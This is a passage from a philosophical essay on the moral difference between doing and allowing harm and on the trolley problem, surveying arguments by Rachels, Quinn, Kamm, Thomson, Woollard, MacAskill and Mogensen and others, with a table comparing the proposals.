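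Another philosopher, Zak Kopeikin, removed the difference in preferences. In his version, Smith and Jones each find the child unconscious in the water, and neither cares whether he kills the child or lets the child die. Each flips a coin to decide. Smith gets heads and holds the child under, while Jones gets tails and lets the child drown. Again, the two seem equally bad.

Hill replies that the coin makes us think about luck, which makes real moral differences harder to see. Suppose two drunk drivers mount the same kerb in the same way, but only one hits a family. If we dwell on luck, their acts start to look equivalent, though even consequentialists would say that the acts differ because their results do. The coin cases would therefore seem equivalent whether or not killing is worse, so they cannot help us decide. This is a good objection to the coin cases. But Rachels's argument was supposed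 to be simpler, and the objection leaves each side trying to explain away the other's intuitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different test, proposed by Kamm. Suppose the child could be brought back to life, but only if we killed the man responsible. Kamm thinks we could kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. If she is right, the men's conduct differs morally even though both behaved despicably. However, Jones could easily have saved the child and was ready to drown him, so some people will doubt that he deserves to be spared.

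Our reactions may also be too coarse to detect a moral difference between doing and allowing. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that nobody can tell apart once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. The men's willingness to kill a child for money could hide a real difference in the same way.

### What one pair of cases can prove

Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, it does not follow that killing and letting die are morally equivalent in every case. Kagan traces this inference to what he calls the additive assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. On that assumption, if killing were worse than letting die in any case, it would be worse by the same amount in every case, and Smith would have to be worse than Jones.

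Kagan asks why the features should add up rather than, for example, multiply. If they multiplied, a feature could make a great difference in one case and none in another. He also points out that the method leads to contradictory conclusions. The rescuer's two choices seem to differ only in that one does harm and the other allows it, yet people judge them differently. If the bathtub case shows that the distinction never matters, then by the same reasoning the boulder case shows that it does.

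This objection also affects the doctrine's defenders, who can no longer treat the boulder case as proof. Woollard accepts this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. Pairs of cases can show at most that people treat the distinction as important, and a critic may still call it an obsession with keeping one's hands clean.

Quinn thought that Rachels had misunderstood the doctrine. He defended it as a claim about rights and justification: it takes more to override someone's right not to be harmed than his right to be helped. This does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. Quinn compared the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out other citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, for instance when they have good grounds for a search. But police who break in without any justification behave at least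 as badly as an ordinary burglar. In Quinn's view, blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden.

Smith and Jones have no justification, so the doctrine does not imply that either is worse. To see whether the difference between doing and allowing matters, we have to give them a justification. Suppose Jones no longer wants the money, and can save two other children drowning next door only by leaving his cousin face down in the bath. He may leave to save them. But if Smith could reach those two only by drowning his cousin, he would have to let them die. This seems the most successful reply to Rachels, because it allows us to agree with him about both men and still accept the doctrine.

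Hill compares two cases in which the reasons are more ordinary. In the first, you spend $3,400 over four years on things like video games, dental work and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the second, you receive the same goods for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. You press buttons in both cases, since that is also how you spend the money, but only the first seems permissible. The cases aren't perfectly matched, because in the first you are spending money that is already yours. Still, it is hard to believe that this makes all the difference unless taking someone's life is harder to justify than declining to pay to save it.

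### Bennett's denial

Bennett argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight of its own. He bases this on an analysis of what the distinction consists in, rather than on pairs of cases. His test compares how many of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm with how many would have avoided it. He sees no reason why these numbers should matter morally.

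Donagan asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been unable to act. This question may seem more important, since nobody blames a man for what happens while he is asleep, but Bennett points out that a sleeping man isn't responsible because he isn't exercising his agency. A man who is awake, sees the danger and does nothing is exercising it, so he isn't excused just because the harm would also have happened if he had been asleep.

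Bennett then explains why killing usually seems worse than letting die. We can usually avoid causing a death without much trouble if only a few of our possible movements would cause it, but preventing a death tends to take effort if nearly all of them would lead to it. People are more to blame for harm they could easily have avoided, so killing tends to be worse. When the two are equally hard to avoid, he sees no moral difference between them.

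This explanation doesn't fit the rescuer, because the same two men die whether he refrains from pushing the boulder or stops to free Charlie. Bennett must therefore say that most people are wrong about one of the cases, and that the rescuer may push the boulder if he may drive on.

Many of Bennett's critics agree that the distinctions he describes have no moral weight, but conclude that he has described the wrong ones. Quinn supports this view by adding five more lives to his cases about Henry. Suppose that while the dust settles, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people if he keeps it still. Quinn thinks he may stay still, even though Bill will die. But in the version with the motion detector, Henry may not move to save five others. Bennett's test counts only the stillness as doing harm, so it is a poor guide to what Henry may do.

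Woollard instead questions whether Bennett's distinction lacks moral weight. If you must make one of a few very specific movements for someone else's benefit, you lose much more freedom than if you must avoid a few. The first requirement in effect puts your body at that person's disposal. Her suggestion shows that Bennett was too quick to call the distinction obviously unimportant, though it does not prove the doctrine.

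### A say over one's own body

Foot defended the doctrine by pairing her negative and positive duties with rights. She claimed that negative rights against interference are generally stronger than positive rights to help. Woollard agrees, but thinks this hardly advances the argument, since anyone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will also doubt that negative rights are stronger.

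Quinn tried to justify the priority of negative rights by eliminating the alternatives. Suppose positive rights took priority, so that we should kill two people if that were the only way to save one. Once we set out to kill the two, they are also in danger of death and have positive rights to be saved, which together outweigh the right of the one. Quinn concludes that this ranking is incoherent.

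If positive and negative rights were equally strong, whether the rescuer may crush Charlie would depend only on whether others stood to gain more than Charlie stood to lose. Two lives outweigh one, so he could crush Charlie to save two people. If only one injured man were in the car and Charlie had more to lose than he did, the rescuer would have to spare Charlie, but only for that reason. Charlie's objection to being crushed would not matter in either case. Quinn argues that if Charlie had so little authority over his body, it would belong to the human community, to be used as the community's interests required, and would not really be his.

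The right Quinn defends must therefore depend on its holder's wishes. If harming Charlie were equally wrong whether or not he agreed, the rule would protect his body without giving him any say over it.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn has shown that people need some rights that can override the general good, but not that these must be negative rights, or rights against being harmed. We could, for example, give rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but she does not see that Quinn's reason for favouring negative rights is any better.

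Woollard tries to close this gap by asking what it takes for something to belong to a person. If anyone may drive my car or take it apart whenever that would be for the best, it isn't really my car. For it to be mine, my needs and wishes must count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it, even if others may sometimes be permitted to override my authority. Woollard thinks the same is true of my body.

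She then distinguishes two ways other people can intrude on what is mine. They can harm it through their actions, as the rescuer does if he pushes the boulder onto Charlie, or their needs can impose a duty on me to use it for their benefit. A constraint against doing harm protects me from other people's actions, and a permission to allow harm protects me from their needs, but a rule about the upper half of the body would not properly protect me from either.

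This is the most promising defence of the doctrine, and it answers Howard-Snyder by explaining why the line falls between doing and allowing. The same idea supports both the constraint against pushing the heavy man and his prerogative not to jump. Neither protection is absolute, and the argument does not establish how many lives would override Charlie's authority over his body. It also will not persuade anyone willing to deny that our bodies belong to us in this sense. A consequentialist can treat personal control over bodies as a useful arrangement, to be set aside when it does more harm than good.

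The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a different objection, that the doctrine can require someone to die for a difference that doesn't matter to the person it is supposed to protect. Suppose Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. On the way she sees Wilfred, but she is too far away to tell whether he is lying hurt by the road and needs her help, or is stuck on a narrow bridge where she can get past only by running him over. Under the doctrine, she may save herself if he is hurt, but must die rather than kill him if he is stuck. Yet Wilfred doesn't care whether he is killed or allowed to die, because he loses the same life either way. He would give up nothing to have one death rather than the other, and a friend who spent money to ensure that any avalanche that killed him was allowed rather than caused would be doing him no favour.

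Saying that Wilfred has a reason to care about being wronged doesn't help, because the question is why killing him wrongs him and letting him die does not. A follower of Woollard can reply that Wilfred has reason to care who has authority over his body, even if he has no preference between the two deaths, just as a patient can object to surgery performed without her consent even if it leaves her no worse off. But it is hard to explain why this authority is worth having without mentioning the security and control it gives people, and the essay accepts such practical justifications. It objects only to treating the distinction as important in itself, so the doctrine may still be defensible on more modest grounds than Quinn had in mind.

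### Holding oneself responsible

Samuel Scheffler tried to defend the distinction between doing and allowing without first analysing it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his 2004 argument, holding ourselves to any moral requirement means seeing ourselves as having reasons to act in one way rather than another, and as having the job of regulating our conduct by those reasons. Regulating our conduct is something we do, not something we let happen, so anyone who accepts a moral requirement already takes special responsibility for what he does.

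Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. Suppose morality required only that we make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world. We would then have to regard everyone's agency, including our own, as a tool for producing good outcomes. But when we hold people to moral requirements, we think they deserve blame for violating them, and whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming them would do any good. Scheffler concludes that we cannot consistently hold people responsible while treating their agency only as a tool.

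It is not clear that Scheffler's argument establishes the doctrine of doing and allowing. A man who decides not to throw a life preserver has regulated his conduct too, and we may blame him for it. Someone could take full responsibility for her behaviour while following the rule that she should save as many people as she can. Scheffler claims only that we need "some distinction of this kind". His argument gives the rescuer a reason to attach special importance to what he does, but it doesn't settle whether saving two people justifies the push.

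Kamm notes that a justification based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without subjective experience, such as a self-driving car. A justification based on the victim can still apply, because a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can.

### Five people on each track

The bystander at the switch looks like a counterexample to the doctrine, since most people think he may kill one person rather than let five die. Derek Parfit used the case this way in 2017, arguing that such cases show that the direction a threat is already heading gives us no reason not to redirect it. If he is right, the bystander needs to consider only how many people are on each track.

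Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. The bystander can let the trolley kill the five ahead of it or turn it onto the other five. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, he could do either, but it seems clear that he must not turn the trolley. So when he may turn a trolley from five people onto one, he may do so despite the difference between killing and letting die, not because the two are equivalent.

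A supporter of Parfit could say that turning the trolley would be pointless if five people die either way. But that explains only why the bystander need not turn it, and Kamm thinks he must not. Graham Oddie, who thinks that killing and letting die are equivalent, worried about an even simpler case. A runaway trolley carrying one passenger is about to crash into an empty trolley, which would kill him. You could instead send it into a brick wall, which would also kill him. Although he dies in a crash either way, many people feel that sending him into the wall would be worse, a feeling Oddie tried to explain away.

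Kamm's case gives good reason to think that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters, but it shows only that the distinction can break a tie. It doesn't show how many extra lives would justify a killing, or why four extra lives seem to be enough at the switch but not on the footbridge.

### Harm already set in motion

The doctrine is harder to apply when someone has started a harmful process and could still stop it. Suppose that this morning a man put poison in a teapot from which somebody drinks every afternoon. If he says nothing, he will have killed the drinker, although keeping quiet is not itself a killing and only allows his earlier act to become one.

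Nathan Hanna uses variations on this case to argue that such conduct differs morally from both doing harm and merely allowing it. In one variation, the poisoner can either warn his one victim or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks he must warn the victim, whereas if keeping quiet were merely allowing harm, he should save the five. In another, five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a narrow mountain path. Hanna thinks he may not do this, whereas if keeping quiet were morally the same as killing the five, he should kill the one instead.

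Ingmar Persson doubts that the doctrine's defenders can justify an intermediate status. They would have to say both that what we do now matters more than what we did earlier, and that harm from our own agency matters more to us than harm from elsewhere. He finds the emphasis on the present mysterious and the special concern about one's own violations self-indulgent.

Hanna's second variation is also a problem for Foot's treatment of Driver. Foot held that the driver may steer into one workman because he would otherwise kill five. The poisoner will also have killed five people unless he kills one, yet Hanna judges that he may not drive over the person on the path. If she is right, having started the danger cannot be the only reason the driver may turn.

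Such cases are less contrived than they look. Charlotte Unruh observes that people who must decide whether to limit the damage from their past carbon emissions are in a similar position.

### The paralysis argument

In trolley cases, the agent knows who will live and who will die. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that once we consider all the effects nobody can foresee, the doctrine of doing and allowing would require us to do as little as possible for the rest of our lives.

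One argument starts with a trip to the supermarket. By driving there, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. That child will affect other people's lives and perhaps have children too. Some of these people will cause fatal car accidents that would not otherwise have happened, while other accidents will be avoided. Over the centuries, your trip may cause and prevent a great many deaths.

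To show why the deaths prevented don't cancel out the deaths caused, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box of enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A below-average roll also saves somebody's life, while any other roll kills somebody. Most opponents of consequentialism would say that you shouldn't shake it, since the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the risk of killing someone. Driving to the supermarket seems to be much the same gamble, except that you get groceries instead of a dollar.

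The argument needs three moral premises:

- The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
- The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
- The reasons for providing a benefit are no stronger than the reasons for allowing someone to receive it.

The argument for the last premise uses a case in which you can either use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should plainly let the five be saved, so doing good yourself doesn't seem to carry extra weight to match the extra weight of doing harm.

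A simple calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose the reason against causing a death has weight *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, and the reasons against allowing a death, for saving a life and for allowing a life to be saved each have weight 1. Suppose also that an unforeseen death and an unforeseen rescue each have probability *p*, whether you go out or stay at home. If you stay at home and allow both, the expected value is *p* − *p* = 0. If you go out and cause both, it is *p* − *kp*, which is negative. Over thousands of unforeseen effects, the combined negative value outweighs the benefit of buying groceries.

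MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd, and treat it as a reason to reject the premises unless we can find another way to avoid it. They consider whether we may ignore effects we cannot foresee, but if "unforeseeable" just means that an effect falls below some fixed level of probability, we could ignore a small risk of killing a million people as readily as the same risk of killing one. It also doesn't help that other people's choices come between the trip and the deaths, because someone who sells weapons to a brutal dictator shares in the harm even though the dictator decides how to use them.

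Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, as judged before the outcome is known. A trip to the supermarket will harm some people in the distant future, but judged beforehand, it is as likely to help each person as to harm them. On this view, there is no special reason against the trip because it doesn't increase anyone's risk.

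MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar proposal, using a case of Kamm's. A town considers buying an ambulance that cannot be stopped from running over a pedestrian when this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. All residents have the same chance of needing the ambulance and the same chance of being in its way, so it would improve everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

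But sooner or later, an identifiable pedestrian will be standing in front of the ambulance, and his risk of death will then rise sharply for the sake of the patients. A shopper on a trip to the supermarket never faces anyone in that position. Unruh's restriction therefore seems a reasonable way to avoid paralysis, though her supporters still have to decide whether the town may buy the ambulance.

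MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response. The argument for staying still leaves out the possibility of acting deliberately to improve the very long-term future, and they think opponents of consequentialism can avoid paralysis by accepting a demanding duty to do so. That would be an uncomfortable result for anyone drawn to the doctrine of doing and allowing partly because it limits how much we must do for others.

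The doctrine would still apply to the bystander under all of these proposals. If he throws the switch, he raises the workman's risk of death from zero to certainty, so even on Unruh's restricted version, he needs the stronger justification that killing requires.

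## When one person may be killed to save five

Most people think the bystander may kill one person to save five, but the surgeon in Transplant and the agent on the footbridge may not. The difference between doing and allowing harm can't explain these judgments, because all three must either kill one person or let five die.

### Killing one or killing five

Thomson breaks Foot's solution into two claims: killing one person is worse than letting five die, and killing five is worse than killing one. The first rules out operating in Transplant, and the second lets the driver turn the trolley, since he will kill five people if he stays on course.

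If the bystander may throw the switch, the first claim is false. Thomson understood why some people feel less sure about the bystander than about the driver. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for other people's safety, whereas the bystander happens to be there. But in 1985 she thought that anyone who sees a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may deflect it onto one, other things being equal. Other things would not be equal if the five were gangsters who had tied the one man to the spur. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that she was wrong to change her mind about the bystander later.

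Thomson tested the second claim by changing the history of Transplant so that the five patients need organs because the surgeon gave them a harmful chemical. In one version, he was overworked and gave it to them by mistake. In another, he wanted to inherit their money but has since repented. He will have killed five people if they die, but only one if he cuts up the healthy young man to save them. Thomson thought the surgeon plainly may not operate in either version.

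She still accepted that killing five is worse than killing one, but denied that this settles what the surgeon may do. He has already poisoned his five patients, so he can now only kill the young man or let the five die. The driver is still choosing between driving into five people and driving into one. Foot's explanation of Driver therefore survives if it covers only choices that are still entirely ahead of the agent.

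Kamm doubts that this restriction is right. She imagines that the driver has been thrown clear of the trolley and lands beside a switch. He is no longer driving, so if he does nothing he lets the five die, but he also becomes their killer because he set the trolley going. Kamm believes he may throw the switch. She considers revising Foot's rule so that a person may kill someone to avoid becoming the killer of others. Without a further limit, though, the revised rule would also permit the repentant surgeon to cut up the young man, since the surgeon would otherwise become the killer of five.

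### What even the driver may not do

Kamm also thinks Foot's solution gives the driver too much freedom. Suppose he cannot steer but can press a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He would still be killing one person instead of five, yet Kamm thinks he may not press it. She uses a button because some people believe that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong.

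Pressing a button might be considered a separate act, and not simply the alternative to running five people down. Kamm therefore arranges the controls so that the driver kills the five if he takes his hands off the controls and topples the man if he keeps them on. Toppling him still seems wrong to her. She also thinks the driver is not permitted to stop the trolley with a bomb if a fragment will kill someone nearby.

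A defender of Foot could insist that the driver should kill as few people as he can, by whatever means, but it would follow that a motorist whose brakes have failed may drag a pedestrian under his wheels to stop the car, which is hard to believe. If Kamm is right about the driver, denying that the bystander may turn the trolley doesn't solve the trolley problem, because we still have to explain why someone who would otherwise kill five people may kill one by steering into him but not by toppling him.

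### Double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, what matters is whether the agent intends the harm or merely foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 allows an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

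- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Secular versions of the doctrine of double effect may drop the absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent and hold only that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen. Michael Walzer adds that agents must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if this means accepting more risk themselves.

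The doctrine seems to fit the trolley cases well. The bystander does not need the workman to die, and would be glad to find the spur empty. Foot remarked that if the man on the track escaped, the driver would not leap off and "brain him with a crowbar". The judge who frames an innocent man, however, needs him to die, and would have to find another way to kill him if the hanging failed.

Foot objects to the doctrine with the case of a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, yet Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas. Kamm's bomb case raises the same difficulty. A defender can reply that the doctrine doesn't permit every unintended harm, because its fourth condition requires the harm to be proportionate to the good. But both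 the hospital case and the switch case involve one death and five lives saved, so proportion alone cannot explain why we judge them differently.

Even together, double effect and the doctrine of doing and allowing don't distinguish the hospital's case from the bystander's. Each would kill one person as a side effect of saving five whom they would otherwise let die. If we accept the usual verdicts, there must be some other morally relevant difference between the two cases.

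Another problem, known as the problem of closeness, is deciding which harms are so bound up with the agent's means that he must intend them. In Foot's example, cave explorers with a stick of dynamite are trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the entrance. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But the agent on the footbridge can say something similar, because he needs the heavy man's body on the track and would be delighted if the man survived. Even the surgeon needs only the organs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

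Our judgments of what someone intends may also depend on our moral verdicts. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia applies this to someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. If we say that he intended the workman's death, but that a person who turns the trolley to save five merely foresaw the death, we may be inferring their intentions from our moral verdicts.

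Kamm adds that a driver may turn the trolley away from the five even if he does so only because the man on the spur is his enemy. If she is right, a bad intention can make us think worse of the driver without making it wrong for him to turn.

### Involving someone in a plan

Quinn revised the doctrine to avoid the problem of closeness. In what he called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further his purpose, and the victim is harmed at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn thought direct agency needs more offsetting benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but he didn't think it is always wrong.

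The agent on the footbridge now counts as exercising direct agency because his plan requires the heavy man to be in front of the trolley, whether or not he wants the man dead. The surgeon's plan also requires the young man's body, but the bystander doesn't need the workman for anything. Quinn's explanation is that direct agency adds to the harm an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

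Quinn's distinction is a clear improvement on the older doctrine, because it identifies what seems wrong with pushing the man without relying on a fine distinction between his death and the blow that kills him. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, agrees that the traditional version becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means include only what is strictly necessary to the plan, though he criticizes Quinn's repair. Quinn's distinction also doesn't explain Foot's hospital case, since the sixth patient has no part in anyone's plan, and its implications are disputed when a little more track is added to the trolley case.

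### The loop

In Thomson's loop case (Loop), the spur rejoins the main line, so a trolley sent along it would come back and hit the five from the other side if the workman on the spur were not heavy enough to stop it. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, because she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

Thomson had suggested that an agent uses one person to save five only if he could not have saved them if that person had vanished just beforehand. By this test, the surgeon uses the young man, but the original bystander doesn't use the workman. In Loop, however, the bystander needs the workman, because he could not save anyone if the spur were empty. Thomson concluded that the wrongness of using people cannot explain why the surgeon may not operate.

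People are much less sure about Loop than Thomson was. In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) reports an online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser. About 90% of respondents said it is permissible to divert the trolley in the ordinary switch case, and about 90% said it is impermissible to shove the man off the bridge. They split roughly evenly over a case modelled on Loop. A supporter of Quinn can therefore reject Thomson's verdict without going against common opinion.

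Kamm tries to defend turning the trolley in Loop by distinguishing doing something in order to hit the man from doing it because it will hit him. Otsuka recalls her example of a host who throws a party knowing that the guests will clean up afterwards. The host might not throw it otherwise, but doesn't throw it in order to get them to clean. Similarly, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and is willing to do so only because the workman will keep it from coming back.

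Otsuka doubts that anyone can distinguish such cases from the footbridge case. He describes a variation by Derek Parfit in which the loop starts out empty. The diverted trolley presses a lever, which drops a person from a bridge into its path. If the bystander may turn the trolley in this case, he may save the five by making someone fall from a bridge in front of it, which is very close to what most people forbid in Fat Man. Otsuka also agrees with Fischer that it cannot matter morally whether a train "is shunted to the right or upward".

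### Moving a threat

In 1985, Thomson proposed that we may save five people by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, provided the means we use don't themselves infringe a serious right of that person. She called this a "distributive exemption" because the agent distributes a harm that will fall on someone whatever he does.

This explains Foot's hospital case, where the patients' ailments already threaten the five, while the fumes would be a new threat to the sixth. Thomson thought it equally wrong to pump up a ceiling that is about to collapse on five patients if doing so releases fumes into another patient's room. But if fumes from the building next door are already drifting toward five patients, she thought we may deflect them toward one.

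In Fat Man, the agent does make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, so Thomson relied on her condition about means. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he is unharmed, but turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, the bystander would not have wronged him.

The push looks more like the switch if the man is leaning on a low handrail and will fall if the agent wobbles it, since wobbling a handrail doesn't wrong anybody. Thomson answered that the agent's means of making the trolley threaten the man include everything he must succeed in doing by wobbling the handrail. The trolley will not threaten the man unless the agent topples him, so toppling him is one of those means.

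She also had to allow for minor rights. If the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing the workman's land, or needs the workman's nail file to work it, many people think he may still turn the trolley. Her proposal must therefore rule out only serious infringements, which makes it less convincing. A man toppled onto a mattress has a complaint, but hardly one that outweighs five lives. Toppling him onto the track is so serious because the trolley will kill him there. But the trolley will also kill the workman, so we need to know why infringing his right not to have it sent toward him isn't just as serious.

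Thomson thought that the workman has a complaint. In her view the bystander permissibly infringes his right to life, which would explain why people feel uneasy about turning the trolley and think it optional. But she admitted that she did not see clearly why there should be an exemption for diverting a threat and for nothing else.

In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a large turntable, or lazy Susan, in the path of a trolley that nobody can divert. A bystander can swing them to safety, but their arrival on the other side will start a rockslide that kills someone. Turning the table creates a new threat to that person instead of moving the one the five faced. If the bystander may still turn it, as Kamm supposes, Thomson's exemption for moving a threat is too narrow.

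### Kamm's principle

Kamm looks instead at how the harm is related to the good that the agent brings about. If nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's leaving the main track is their becoming safe, not a cause of it as medicine is a cause of recovery. The workman dies as a result of the same movement. Kamm compares this with a case in which a bystander stops the trolley by sending a second trolley into it, and the second trolley kills someone on the way. In that case, the second trolley is a mere means of making the five safe, and it kills directly.

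Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, roughly, allows an agent to harm someone if the harm results from the greater good itself, from a component of that good, or from something that amounts to it, as the trolley's moving away does. It forbids using a mere means that directly causes the harm, or using the harm itself as a mere means. The principle therefore permits turning the trolley or the table, and forbids the bomb, the hospital's gas and the push. Kamm thinks a mere means may be acceptable if it kills only indirectly. For example, she thinks the hospital might use the gas if it were harmless but stirred up air currents that carried germs to another patient.

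Loop is harder to fit in, because the workman must be hit for the five to survive. Kamm points out that turning the trolley removes the danger the five first faced. The workman's body protects them only from a new danger, the returning trolley, which the turn created. She contrasts this with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the tractor will stop only if the diverted trolley hits the man. His body would then be needed to remove a danger that the turn did not create, and Kamm thinks diverting the trolley may be wrong.

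She admits that her principle fails in a slightly different version of the tractor case, where the diverted trolley kills the man as a side effect and then presses a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible. But the five are still in the tractor's path when the trolley moves away, so its moving away doesn't amount to their being safe, and the principle wrongly forbids turning it.

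Kamm suggests that a simpler idea may underlie these distinctions. The bystander substitutes one person for five when he turns the trolley, but subordinates a man to the five when he pushes him in front of it. This difference is easier to care about than the one between causing the five to be safe and making them safe. But we need the complicated principle again to decide whether a new case involves substitution or subordination. Lillehammer summarizes her later version, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, as starting from the thought that goods "brought about improperly" are not morally justified.

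### Sharing a risk fairly

FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, argues that Foot's theory needs only minor revisions. He bases his solution on reasonable norms for sharing the risk that innocent people will be killed in public spaces. Runaway vehicles endanger anyone near a track or a road. If it is reasonable for everyone to share that danger on terms that let people steer it toward fewer victims, the bystander does not treat the workman unjustly by throwing the switch.

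This idea would help with one of Thomson's cases. A mayor has put picnic tables on a disused spur and guaranteed that no trolley will ever run there. He is later at the switch, with five workmen on the main track and a convalescent eating lunch on the spur. Thomson thought he may not turn the trolley, though to her surprise some people disagreed. On FitzPatrick's approach, one could say that the mayor's promise removed the convalescent from the pool of people sharing the risk.

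It is difficult to say which risks are reasonable to share. A rule that allowed surgeons to kill one patient for every five they saved might also improve everyone's chances of survival, but few people would call it reasonable, so a lower overall risk is not enough. It seems right that people can't be expected to share the risk of being used to save others, but that brings back the question Quinn was trying to answer. Thomson also doubted that turning the trolley is permissible because the workmen accepted the risks of their job. She thought the bystander may turn it even if all six people had been shoved out of helicopters, and those people would hardly have chosen to be in a public space at all.

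### The proposals compared

In the table below, "wrong" marks verdicts that most people reject, and "disputed" marks verdicts on which people disagree. The table assumes that, under double effect, saving five lives justifies killing one person as a side effect but not intentionally, and that, under Quinn's view, it justifies killing him by indirect agency but not by direct agency.

| Proposal | Driver | Bystander | Fat Man | Loop | Transplant |
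|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: killing one is worse than letting five die | May turn | May not turn (wrong) | May not push, but a driver may topple him (wrong) | May not turn (disputed) | May not operate |
| Double effect, with only strictly necessary means intended | May turn | May turn | May push (wrong) | May turn (disputed) | May operate (wrong) |
| Double effect, with closely connected harms also intended | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not turn (disputed) | May not operate |
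| Quinn: direct and indirect agency | May turn | May turn | May not push | May not turn (disputed) | May not operate |
| Thomson in 1985: moving a threat | May turn | May turn | May not push | May turn (disputed) | May not operate |
| Kamm: Principle of Permissible Harm | May turn | May turn | May not push | May turn (disputed) | May not operate |
| FitzPatrick: fairly shared risk | May turn | May turn | Depends on which risks are reasonable to share | Depends on the same question (disputed) | Depends on the same question |
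| Act consequentialism | Must turn | Must turn (disputed) | Must push (wrong) | Must turn (disputed) | Must operate (wrong) |

Several proposals get every case right except Loop, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because philosophers designed them with these cases in mind. The proposals fail in cases invented later or for another purpose, such as the turntable, the second version of the tractor, and Foot's gas.

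### Whether to push, and whether to stop looking

Act consequentialists don't need a principle that separates the cases, because they think the agent should save the five in all of them. They can explain our horror at pushing someone as a useful reaction, since in real life people who kill for the general good are usually mistaken or dangerous.

The best argument for pushing the man is that everyone else has had trouble distinguishing it from turning the trolley. Adding some track turns Bystander into Loop, and adding a lever and a bridge turns Loop into Parfit's case. No single change seems to matter much, yet the final case is close to pushing someone. So if the bystander may turn the trolley, perhaps the agent may push the man.

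However, someone who is certain that pushing is wrong can take the same steps in the other direction and conclude that turning the trolley is wrong in Loop too, and perhaps even in Bystander. The steps therefore give us reason to doubt that the usual verdicts are all correct, but they don't show which one we should give up. Consequentialists also have to accept that the hospital should make the gas and that the surgeon should cut up the young man. For most people, this counts against consequentialism more than the lack of an agreed principle counts in its favor.

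A sceptic may conclude that no principle can be found. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* acknowledges that no solution is uncontroversial, and Kamm describes a method in which each principle leads to a new counterexample, which leads to a new principle. Thomson thought it was a mistake to expect precision. She said it would be enough if the cases in which we are unsure how to apply a principle were the same cases in which we are unsure what the agent may do. That is a sensible standard, but her own proposal doesn't meet it. In Loop, it is clear that the same trolley threatens the workman, and as clear as in Bystander that turning it infringes no right in itself, yet people are evenly divided over whether the bystander may turn it.

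The verdicts need not be arbitrary just because no one has found a single principle behind them. Woollard thinks that trolley cases call for moral distinctions besides the one between doing and allowing, and there is no obvious reason one rule should cover them all. Quinn's distinction gives a good reason not to push the man even though it cannot explain what is wrong with the gas.

Fried (2012), in *What does matter*, makes a more practical objection. She argues that principles drawn from trolley cases can't be applied to useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk, though such activities account for nearly all the non-criminal harm people do to others. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless try to answer her by treating risk imposition as a kind of harm and extending the distinction between direct and indirect agency to cover it. An ordinary motorist doesn't need to involve a pedestrian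 in his plans, so the risk he imposes is indirect and therefore easier to justify. But this doesn't settle how much risk he may impose to get to work.

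## When a person must bear the cost himself

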